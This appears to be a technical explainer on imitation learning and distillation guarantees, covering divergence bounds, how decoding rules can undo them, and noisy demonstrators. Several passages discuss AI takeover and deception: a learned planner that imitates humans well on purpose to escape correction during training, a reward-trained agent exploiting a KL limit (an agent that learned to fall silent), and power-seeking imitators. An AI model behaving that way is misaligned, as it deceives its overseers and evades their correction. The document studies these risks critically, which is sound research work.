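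Changing the per-step loss doesn't help. The proof covers forward KL, mixtures of forward and reverse KL, and clipped losses, whether training uses all past conversations or only the latest batch. The generous student does something 99.99% of the time that the teacher does 1% of the time. In the negotiation, the modest student just as often does something that the teacher practically never does, so all of these losses are larger for the modest student's error.

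To fix this, Liu and colleagues weight each situation by how often the student under evaluation would reach it. The modest student reaches a negotiation about a hundredth as often as the generous one, so its failure there gets a weight of 0.01. They cap the weight at 1, because a situation that is rare in the data could otherwise have an enormous influence. They also cap each student's total loss on a conversation at 1. On a typical complaint, the generous student then has a loss of 1 and the modest one has a loss of 0.01.

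The full algorithm keeps a score for every policy in the class. It repeatedly draws a policy, favouring those with good scores, runs it in a conversation, and uses the weighted losses to compare every other policy with it. This achieves the order-B guarantee in the first row of the table. A neural network has far too many possible weight settings to score each one, and Liu and colleagues leave designing and testing practical versions to future work. Their example is also a worst case with only two students to choose from. A real network could learn to offer less compensation and negotiate better at the same time, if it had the capacity.

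### The cost of hearing about one action at a time

A student that sees only the teacher's probability for its own action can miss what the teacher prefers. Suppose the teacher strongly favours one of 50,000 tokens and the student has no idea which. Each token the student tries reveals only whether it is the favoured one, so finding that token takes about 25,000 attempts on average. Seeing the teacher's full distribution once would reveal it, and a single reply written by the teacher very probably would too.

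This is the idea behind the lower bound in the table's last row. When m is 50,000, the extra factor m/log(em) is about 4,200. When b is 3, m is at most 20 and the factor is about 5. The larger factor applies only if the student starts with no information about the teacher's token probabilities. A student pretrained on similar text usually gives the teacher's most likely token a reasonable probability, so methods that use only the sampled token, such as Thinking Machines' method, probably lose much less in practice.

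Teacher-written conversations avoid this problem because the teacher's choices show what it prefers. The learner in the table's middle row uses Rohatgi and colleagues' estimator, which minimizes the sum over logged conversations of −log(1 + Q(τ)/P(τ)). A conversation that the student would never produce adds 0 to the sum, compared with infinity under log loss, and one that it produces exactly as often as the teacher does adds −0.69, so no single conversation can rule out an otherwise good student. Minimizing the sum bounds the Hellinger distance, and the ceiling on Q/P converts that bound to one on reverse KL, larger by a factor of order b.

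If the model class is well specified, a company with only human logs could use nearly the same approach with ordinary log loss. But it would have to assume the upper bound on Q/P, which already rules out every action that humans never take.

### Reverse KL on the teacher's conversations

If all the teacher's probabilities are available, the obvious way to use its conversations is to average the student's per-step reverse KLs along them. This achieves the best possible rate when the class is well-specified, but can fail under misspecification because the teacher's conversations include situations that a good student would avoid.

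Consider two students that are each very bad at one procedure, diverging from the teacher by 50 nats on it. Half of all conversations give an opportunity to start an insurance claim, and half a warranty repair. The careful student is very bad at insurance claims and never starts one, while the teacher starts one in 1% of the conversations where it could. The reckless student is very bad at warranty repairs but starts them 1.4% of the time, a hundred times as often as the teacher.

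| | Careful student | Reckless student |
|---|---|---|
| True reverse KL | 0.005 | 0.364 |
| Average loss on the teacher's conversations | 0.255 | 0.028 |
| The same, with each conversation's loss capped at 1 | 0.010 | 0.025 |

The plain average selects the reckless student, whose true reverse KL is about 72 times higher. Liu and colleagues show that the plain average's approximation factor can be of order B²/log B. Capping each conversation's loss at 1 corrects the ranking here and reduces the factor to order B in every case, matching the lower bound. The cap works because it prevents a rare conversation with a very large loss from dominating the average. Capping also keeps averages over the teacher's conversations within a constant factor of averages over the student's own.

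In theory, a learner can minimize reverse KL about as well from the teacher's texts as from the student's. In Piskorz and colleagues' experiments, however, reverse KL often did badly on teacher-written texts. The theory assumes the learner finds the exact minimum of a capped objective over a finite class, whereas the experiments start from a particular student and follow the gradient of an uncapped objective.

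A theorem in the same September 2026 paper covers two sources of text that produce nearly the same situations, meaning that the total variation between them is small. Both sources cause nearly the same gradient updates with forward KL, provided that the network's scores respond to its weights at a limited rate, but with reverse KL the updates can differ by any amount.

The slopes from the earlier section explain why. Suppose the student splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and the teacher gives one of them probability e⁻³⁰ (about one in ten trillion). The slope for that token is 7.5 under reverse KL and 0.5 under forward KL, where it can never exceed 1. If this situation appears in an extra 1% of one source's texts, the reverse-KL update changes by about 0.075 and the forward-KL update by about 0.005. The reverse-KL change grows without limit as the teacher's probability for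 the token approaches zero.

The theorem covers only updates that treat the sampled texts as fixed, and reverse KL does have a bound when the log ratios between student and teacher are limited. The theorem also doesn't establish which source of texts gives the better student. The experiments mixed student and teacher to produce a range of sources, and accuracy on an arithmetic task varied far more with the source under reverse KL than under forward KL. Limiting the overall size of each update made reverse KL more stable.

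### A model standing in for the human

Many developers want a bound relative to people and have only a model trained on human text. They can train the model with log loss, call it M, and then hold the imitator close to M in reverse KL. The result is a bound on KL(Q‖M). Its relation to the quantity they wanted is

KL(Q‖M) = KL(Q‖P) + (average over the *imitator's* behaviour) log(P/M),

as long as the human gives some probability to everything the imitator does. Training M with log loss reduces the average of the same log ratio over the *human's* behaviour, which leaves M almost free in situations and actions that humans avoid. Wherever M gives an action more probability than the human does, the ratio P/M is below 1 and KL(Q‖M) understates the true divergence.

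For example, the add-one smoothing from an earlier section gave account deletion a probability of 1 in 10,004, although the logs contained no deletions. An imitator that deletes the account 1% of the time but otherwise copies this model has a reverse KL of only 0.036 nats from the model. If the staff never delete accounts, the imitator's reverse KL from the staff is infinite.

Smoothing is a crude choice, but Cohen and colleagues prove that an ideal Bayesian model has a similar weakness. Such a model averages the predictions of many hypotheses about how the human behaves, weighting each by how well it has predicted the data so far. In a new situation, the data don't determine what the human would do, so the model has to give some probability to actions the human would never take.

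Their proof uses an idealized model whose hypotheses are all the computer programs that could generate the human's behaviour. Each extra bit of length halves a program's initial weight.

1. **Pick an event that has never happened.** It might be the first complaint about a product that the company has yet to launch.
2. **Modify every hypothesis.** Each program has a variant that makes the same predictions until the event and afterwards predicts whatever earns the highest customer-satisfaction score. If describing the event, the score and the search for high-scoring actions takes Δ extra bits, the variant's initial weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's.
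3. **Notice that the logs can't separate them.** Every logged conversation took place before the event, so original and variant have predicted equally well and the ratio of their weights hasn't changed.
4. **Add up the cost.** After the event, the model gives score-chasing behaviour at least 2^(−Δ) of its probability. An agent that switches to this behaviour has a total reverse KL from the model of at most Δ bits, or 0.69·Δ nats, for as long as it continues.

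If Δ were 300 bits, the total would be about 208 nats. With a limit of 0.01 nats per token, an agent would be allowed that much after about 21,000 tokens. It could then pursue the score indefinitely, even if no employee would ever behave that way.

Collecting more logs barely improves the bound, because they affect it only by recording simple events, which are then no longer unprecedented. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They illustrate this by comparing the simplest unprecedented event in a person's last month of life with the simplest one in their second month.

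Nobody can run this ideal model, and a language model isn't explicitly Bayesian, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to current systems. The earlier experiment with Mixtral, in which the agent learned to fall silent, supports part of the argument. With a reverse KL of ten nats, an agent can always do something the model does in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that a teacher keeps answering a student with silence in even that share of real conversations. If they are right, the agent's reverse KL from the human writers is above ten nats, while its reverse KL from the model is not. Nobody can measure the reverse KL from the human writers, so this conclusion rests on a judgement about human conversations.

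The experiment also shows why the total KL matters more than the average per token. When the researchers lengthened the conversations and kept the total KL allowance the same, the average per token fell. But the share of silent replies stayed about the same with an allowance of 10 nats and rose with 20, because the agent had more of the conversation left after switching.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious alternative, which keeps every hypothesis about the human that is still reasonably plausible and gives each action the *lowest* probability that any of them assigns to it. Suppose two hypotheses about refund requests remain. Under one, staff approve 70% of requests and ask for a receipt in 30%. Under the other, they approve 60%, ask for a receipt in 39% and delete the account in 1%. The cautious model approves 60%, asks for a receipt in 30% and never deletes the account. In the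 remaining 10% of cases, it asks a human for help.

If the true hypothesis is in the plausible set, the cautious model never gives an action more probability than the human does. Replacing the human's probability P with a smaller or equal one cannot decrease log(Q/P), where Q is the imitator's probability, so an imitator within k nats of the cautious model is also within k nats of the human. Any imitator with a finite divergence from the cautious model therefore gives zero probability to actions the human never takes. The true hypothesis stays in the set with probability at least 1 − δ if the plausibility threshold is below δ times that hypothesis's initial weight, but nobody knows this weight in advance.

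The cautious model asks for help less and less often. The sum of the cubes of its probabilities of asking, over all time, is finite, so only a finite number of steps can have more than a 10% chance of a request. Like the ideal Bayesian model, it cannot be computed, and Cohen and colleagues have no tractable approximation to test. They suggest that an ensemble of models might be a step towards one, but where catastrophic outcomes are possible, they hesitate to endorse it without a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant hypotheses.

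## Judging a safety claim that rests on a divergence bound

On Arbital, Paul Christiano described and then criticized the basic safety argument for imitation. He imagined a machine that predicts what its user would do if the user were operating it by remote control, and then does that. Such a machine "never does anything you wouldn't do", so it won't scheme to take over the world unless its user would. This is appealing because it would rule out most catastrophes without anyone having to foresee each one.

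Christiano gave up the guarantee for machines that can't match the human, such as the slow block-stacking robot. He later gave a more modest reason to think imitation is safer than reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to earn high ratings from people. He argued that an imitator won't deliberately do what its demonstrator wouldn't, whereas a model trained on ratings may find creative and harmful ways to earn them.

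A claim that an imitator will never take an action the human wouldn't needs a stronger guarantee than a claim that it won't do so deliberately. Of the four divergences, only a finite reverse KL rules out every action that the human never takes, and human logs can't establish that it is finite. The weaker claim can rest on a small forward KL or Hellinger distance, which log-loss training aims for. Log loss never rewards actions the human doesn't take, so any that remain are leftover errors rather than the product of a search for ways to reach a goal. The weaker claim is reassuring only if those errors are mostly harmless, and none of the four divergences can confirm that, because they all treat a garbled sentence and a deleted account alike.

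### Indistinguishable from a human

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) defends a stronger conclusion, that even a very advanced imitator would probably not cause human extinction. Cohen and Hutter argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they had, so an imitator that did both would be easy to tell from a person. Training pushes the imitator towards being indistinguishable from people, which they consider a safe target, so they think anyone who predicts a catastrophe should explain carefully how training goes wrong.

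Total variation determines how well the imitator can be distinguished from the human. Given one conversation that is equally likely to come from either, the best possible judge identifies the source with probability (1 + TV)/2. For the leaky imitator, which deletes the customer's account in 5% of conversations, that probability is 52.5%.

An imitator that seldom causes a catastrophe is hard to tell from a human, even though a catastrophe is easy to recognize when it happens. If the imitator copied the human perfectly except in one run in a million, the best judge would correctly identify which of them produced a run 50.00005% of the time. Excluding a rare catastrophe therefore requires either an extremely small total variation or a limit on how much likelier the imitator is than the human to cause one. Cohen and Hutter don't derive either. They argue from the direction in which training pushes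 and from the lack of a convincing story about how it might fail.

The premise about history also has a gap. No human has controlled humanity because none has been able to, so the historical record is little evidence of what people would do with that ability. An imitator no more capable than a person would be safe on this point because it would lack the ability too. For a much more capable imitator, the argument would depend on how people would behave in a position nobody has ever held.

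### Could a good imitator contain a planner?

Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, argues that because people plan, a flexible model that successfully imitates them and favours simple explanations of their decisions should learn something like a planning process. The model probably won't recover the human process exactly, and it might miss the limits on how far ahead people plan or how much they care about any one goal. A planner without those limits could seek power as a means to its ends. Krueger was unsure how serious this problem is, since the errors might be harmless and developers could choose models that can't plan.

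Cohen and Hutter reply that human data contradict the dangerous hypothesis. Nobody has ever taken over the world to make sure of finishing a task, and even very thorough human work looks nothing like that. Suppose one hypothesis is that the support staff do whatever earns the best customer rating. If, in 1% of conversations, it gives the staff's actual reply half the probability that an accurate hypothesis does, and it does no better in the rest, then 10,000 conversations reduce its relative likelihood by a factor of at least 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

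This works less well against a planner that acts like the staff in every logged situation but differently in some new one, because the two can't be told apart from the logs. Cohen and Hutter respond that such a hypothesis is needlessly complicated, because it has to describe human behaviour in most contexts and optimal behaviour in a few special ones. The earlier theorem about unprecedented events also includes a penalty for this complexity. If describing the switch takes 300 extra bits, the ideal Bayesian model is guaranteed only to give it a probability of at least 2⁻³⁰⁰, about 5 × 10⁻⁹¹. If the actual probability is close to that minimum, an imitator that simply samples from the model will practically never make the switch. An agent trained for reward can seek the switch out, so the theorem is a reason to worry about reward training under a KL limit, but it is compatible with optimism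 about pure imitation. Nobody knows how large the complexity penalty would be for an actual neural network.

Krueger has also suggested that a network might learn to plan in general before it learns the limits of human planning, which would create a dangerous period during training. Cohen and Hutter expect training to correct a planner if a small change would make it fit better. That helps with the finished model, but not with one that somebody uses before training has corrected it.

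Cohen and Hutter also consider a related argument, adapted from Hubinger and colleagues (2019), that a planner could imitate well on purpose so that training leaves it unchanged and it can pursue its own goal later. They reply that a planner that emerges only because it helps with prediction has no reason to model a world that continues after the next training update. They add that if the planner's only useful job is to approve whatever an imitating part of the network proposes, training should reduce it to something that always approves, though they concede that this depends on the network's design.

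Such a planner matches the human perfectly while it waits, so forward KL, reverse KL, Hellinger distance and total variation are all zero, and the choice between them makes no difference. A bound could address Krueger's worry only if it covered the situations in which people will use the system, including those missing from the data.

### Checking a claimed bound

Suppose a company claims with 99% confidence that in at most 0.4% of conversations, its assistant does something no employee would do. It bases this claim on the example of log-loss training on 10,000 conversations with a million policies, where Hel² was at most 0.0037.

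The company should first decide which error it fears. If it fears that the assistant will delete accounts, the claim addresses that directly. If it fears that the assistant will drop a safeguard employees use, it needs a separate calculation. For example, if employees ask a colleague in 5% of conversations, a Hel² of 0.0037 guarantees that the assistant does so in at least 2.7%. But if they use some other safeguard in only one conversation in a thousand, the assistant may never use it and still have the same Hel².

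A lost safeguard can sometimes be restated as something the staff never do. If employees always hand over a customer who reports a gas leak, then a leak report without a handover never happens under the staff, and the 0.4% limit applies to it. This limit can still be too weak to help. If one customer in 2,000 (0.05%) reports a leak, the assistant could mishandle every report and stay well within the limit.

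The meaning of the 0.4% also depends on whether it refers to whole conversations or to single steps. If errors are independent, a rate of 0.4% per reply would affect 18% of conversations with 50 replies, and a rate of 0.4% per token would affect 87% of 500-token replies. A per-step figure measured on human logs also does not show how the assistant behaves after its first error.

The company must also have proved the bound for its staff, not for a model of them. The example of the smoothed model that deleted accounts shows that an imitator can be close to a model of the humans and infinitely far from the humans themselves in reverse KL. Cohen and colleagues describe all cutting-edge language models as reinforcement learning agents with a KL penalty that keeps them close to a purely predictive model. Any guarantee from that penalty is relative to the predictive model, and Cohen and Hutter's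 argument about pure imitators doesn't cover the resulting agents.

The proof of the 0.4% figure assumed that the policy class contains the staff's policy. That is hard to verify when the policy is a human one, but the company can test individual consequences of the bound without this assumption. If reviewers read 10,000 of the assistant's own conversations and find no account deletions, the company can say with 99% confidence that the assistant deletes accounts in at most 0.046% of conversations like those. This limit is eight times lower than the theorem's, but the theorem covers every unhuman action at once, including ones that reviewers would miss, such as the messages hidden in Arbital's cat photos.

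Both the theorem and the review assume that future customers behave like those in the data. Suppose that, given the assistant's replies, no sequence of customer messages becomes more than V times as likely as before. The assistant's probabilities haven't changed, so its rate of unhuman conversations can grow by a factor of at most V. With V = 10, the 0.4% could rise to as much as 4%. If the company launches a new product, some customer messages may have had no chance of appearing in the old logs, and then no finite V exists. A customer trying to trick the assistant will look for the conversations in which it fails. The bound also stops applying if the assistant keeps learning after deployment, because Q is then no longer the distribution the company bounded.

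Most guarantees cover tasks that restart, as each support conversation does. In a world that doesn't restart, one mistake during learning can change everything that follows. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, address this case with an imitator that can ask the demonstrator to act in its place, and does so less and less often. If an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting the whole time, they can bound its probability under the imitator. The guarantee requires the demonstrator to be available when the imitator encounters something new, so it doesn't apply to a company that has only old logs.

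The last check is to multiply the bound by the number of runs. At 0.4% per conversation, a million conversations may include 4,000 with something no employee would do. To bring the expected number down to one, the company needs a Hel² of at most one in a million. Under the same theorem, that takes about 37 million logged human conversations, or 37 for each one the assistant handles. The sharper proof for unhuman actions halves this requirement, but even half is far more than most companies could collect.

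The 99% confidence leaves a 1% chance that the logs were misleading. This chance applies once, to the trained assistant, so if the company is unlucky, the limit may fail for all million conversations together. Reducing the chance to one in a million takes only 50% more logs. These figures may be good enough for an error that the company can undo, such as deleting an account that has a backup. They are far too weak to rule out an irreversible catastrophe, so a claim to have ruled one out has to rest mainly on other evidence.

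### How decoding can undo a guarantee

A bound on the trained policy doesn't automatically apply to the policy customers use, because developers often apply a *decoding* rule that changes a language model's learned probabilities before each token is sampled. *Top-p* or *nucleus* sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, removes the others and rescales. *Temperature* sampling raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales.

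The table applies these rules to the leaky imitator, treating its decision as a single choice.

| | Human | Leaky imitator | Top-p, 0.90 | Top-p, 0.95 | Temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settles the request | 60% | 57% | 63.2% | 59.8% | 73.8% |
| Asks for details | 35% | 33.25% | 36.8% | 34.9% | 25.1% |
| Asks a colleague | 5% | 4.75% | 0 | 0 | 0.5% |
| Deletes the account | 0 | 5% | 0 | 5.2% | 0.6% |
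| Forward KL | | 0.0513 | ∞ | ∞ | 0.106 |
| Reverse KL | | ∞ | 0.0513 | ∞ | ∞ |
| Total variation | | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.052 | 0.14 |

Settling the request and asking for details have a combined probability of 90.25%, so top-p sampling with p = 0.90 keeps only those two actions. This removes both the account deletions and the requests for help, producing exactly the narrow imitator. Forward and reverse KL swap values, but total variation and Hellinger distance stay the same, so a developer who monitored only those two distances would not notice that the assistant had stopped asking for help.

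Raising p to 0.95 makes matters worse. Deleting the account is slightly more likely than asking a colleague, so the rule allows the deletion again but still excludes asking for help. No rule that selects actions from most to least likely could allow asking for help while excluding the deletion.

This example puts all the unhuman probability on one action. In a more favourable case, Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, model a language model as a mixture of the true distribution and a nearly uniform one. They attribute the nearly uniform part to forward KL, which heavily penalizes a model for giving almost no probability to a word that then appears. If the leaky imitator spread its 5% evenly over 50,000 unhuman tokens, each would have a probability of one in a million. A rule that removed only tokens below 0.0009 would then delete all of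 them, keep the request for help and restore the human's distribution exactly. Top-p with p = 0.90 would still remove the request.

Hewitt and colleagues object to top-p for this reason. After the word "Donald", GPT-2 large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96, so top-p with p = 0.95 allows no other continuation. They recommend a low threshold that falls further when many words are plausible. But any threshold that removes an unhuman word also removes a rare human word of the same probability. A threshold also helps only if each unhuman word has a low probability, and a systematic error, such as an invented discount code, may have a high one.

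They also suggest a variant of total variation with separate penalties for human behaviour the rule removes and unhuman behaviour it leaves in place. The leaky imitator has penalties of 0 and 0.05, and top-p with p = 0.90 changes them to 0.05 and 0. Unlike ordinary total variation, this variant lets a company that considers a lost request for help ten times as bad as an unhuman reply give the first penalty ten times the weight.

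Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *On the Efficacy of Sampling Adapters*, suggest that these truncation rules are popular because they trade *recall*, the ability to produce everything humans write, for *precision*, the share of output that is good. They argue that precision usually matters more, because one bad output leaves a lasting impression, while users may never notice that the model can't produce a particular sentence. In their experiments, truncation worsened measures of recall but, with suitable settings, improved measures of precision, which tracked the quality of whole texts best.

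The paper's main measure of precision, reverse cross-entropy, is reverse KL without the entropy term that rewards variety. An assistant gets the best possible score by always taking the human's most likely action, which here means settling every request and never asking anyone. The measure doesn't detect that the asking is missing, and for a safeguard that may be the dangerous loss.

A decoding rule that excludes few individual tokens can still rule out most whole replies. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) defines an exclusion rate to measure how much a decoding rule excludes human token choices. If a rule excluded 1% of the tokens that people write, independently at each step, the model could not produce 99.3% of human 500-token replies. Total variation over whole replies would then be at least 0.993, however well the model had learned. The original guarantee would no longer hold, even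 if most of the excluded tokens were harmless synonyms. A developer can check for this by running the decoding rule over human logs and looking at which replies it excludes, especially those that contain a safeguard.

### Human errors at the human rate

If the assistant passes every check and Q equals P, all four divergences are zero, and the assistant still makes the staff's mistakes as often as they do. If employees insult one customer in a thousand, an assistant that handles a million conversations will insult about a thousand customers. A bound limits how far the assistant's rate can differ from the human rate, but it doesn't lower the human rate.

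An imitator copies deliberate wrongdoing in the same way. Suppose one employee handles 1% of conversations and steals from every customer who asks for a refund. An assistant that perfectly imitates the pooled logs will steal from about 1% of the customers who ask it for a refund. The company can fire the employee, but it can't remove the thief from an assistant that learned from the whole staff. Cohen and Hutter's premise that very few humans would accept extinction raises the same difficulty, because "very few" may be too many for a system that runs millions of times.

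A company can remove conversations with known misdeeds from its logs before training. The demonstrator is then the staff as they behave in conversations where nobody caught them doing wrong. This works for short conversations, but almost no very long recordings are free of slips.

### Learning from demonstrators who slip

*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman et al., June 2026) studies a learner that has to match a clean policy using data from a demonstrator who departs from that policy with probability η at each step. If the learner knows η and the distribution of these slips, it can add the same slips to each candidate policy and choose the one with the lowest log loss on the recorded data. The usual proof shows that the chosen policy *with slips* is close in Hellinger distance to the clean policy *with slips*.

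Getting from there to the clean policies introduces the exponential factor described earlier, which is about 24,000 for 1% slips and 1,000 steps. No method that uses only logs can avoid exponential growth in the worst case, even if the clean demonstrator is deterministic. For example, if any slip in a procedure sends the customer to another department, the logs show the correct final reply only when every earlier reply was clean, which almost never happens in a long procedure.

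Interaction helps because an employee's mistake doesn't change the conversation. The assistant sends the replies, and the employee only writes down what they would have said at each step. If the employee makes a mistake at step 40, that annotation is wrong, but the customer never sees it, so step 41 is unaffected. The learner can therefore reach situations late in a conversation without needing a long run of human replies without mistakes.

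For a deterministic clean demonstrator, the corresponding factor at any length is (1 + η)/(1 − η)² up to a constant, or about 1.03 for 1% slips. The Hellinger distance here is between the annotations and the imitator's own replies with slips added, in situations the imitator reaches. The factor converts it into a distance between the clean policies. Either direction of KL on the annotations also gives an upper bound, so a developer can train with forward or reverse KL for this purpose.

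When the clean demonstrator varies their actions, the researchers' main algorithm needs a number of conversations that grows as H². Their lower bound grows only as H, and the gap between the two remains open. They also handle slips of unknown frequency if the clean demonstrator is deterministic and no single wrong action accounts for more than a share ρ of the slips. They require η(1 + ρ) < 1, which ensures that the correct action is still the most likely one in every situation. Even a demonstrator who slips 60% of the time meets this condition if each wrong action makes up at most a tenth of the slips, because the correct action then has a probability of at least 40% and each wrong one at most 6%. In this setting, the number of conversations needed does not depend on H, but an employee must annotate every step of each one.

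In one experiment, small transformers were trained to add 31 numbers modulo 7 by writing out the intermediate steps. With a clean demonstrator, cloning from recordings learned fastest. A second, noisy demonstrator had a 20% chance of making an error at each token and wrote random tokens after its first error. With this demonstrator, cloning and standard on-policy distillation learned nothing, even after more than a million interactions. Two variants based on the theory, one for each direction of KL, reached perfect accuracy. They differ from standard distillation mainly because the student writes its most likely token at each step, so its random choices don't add errors to the text that the teacher gives feedback on.

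The researchers also distilled a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters into one with 270 million on school math problems. They made the teacher noisy by sampling at temperature 4, where it solved none of the problems, compared with 60% at temperature 1. The student learned something useful from this noisy teacher only with the reverse-KL variant. These are small experiments, and the noise is artificial.

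Real misconduct fits the model poorly because a slip is a random departure from what the employee usually does, but a dishonest employee may steal at every opportunity. Asking that employee for annotations would only produce more theft. The method for unknown slips also assumes that each situation has one correct reply. If employees correctly settle 95% of a certain kind of request and ask a colleague about the other 5%, their annotations look the same as those of employees who should settle every request but slip and ask a colleague 5% of the time. Keeping only the most likely reply would correct the second group's errors but also remove the first group's requests for help.
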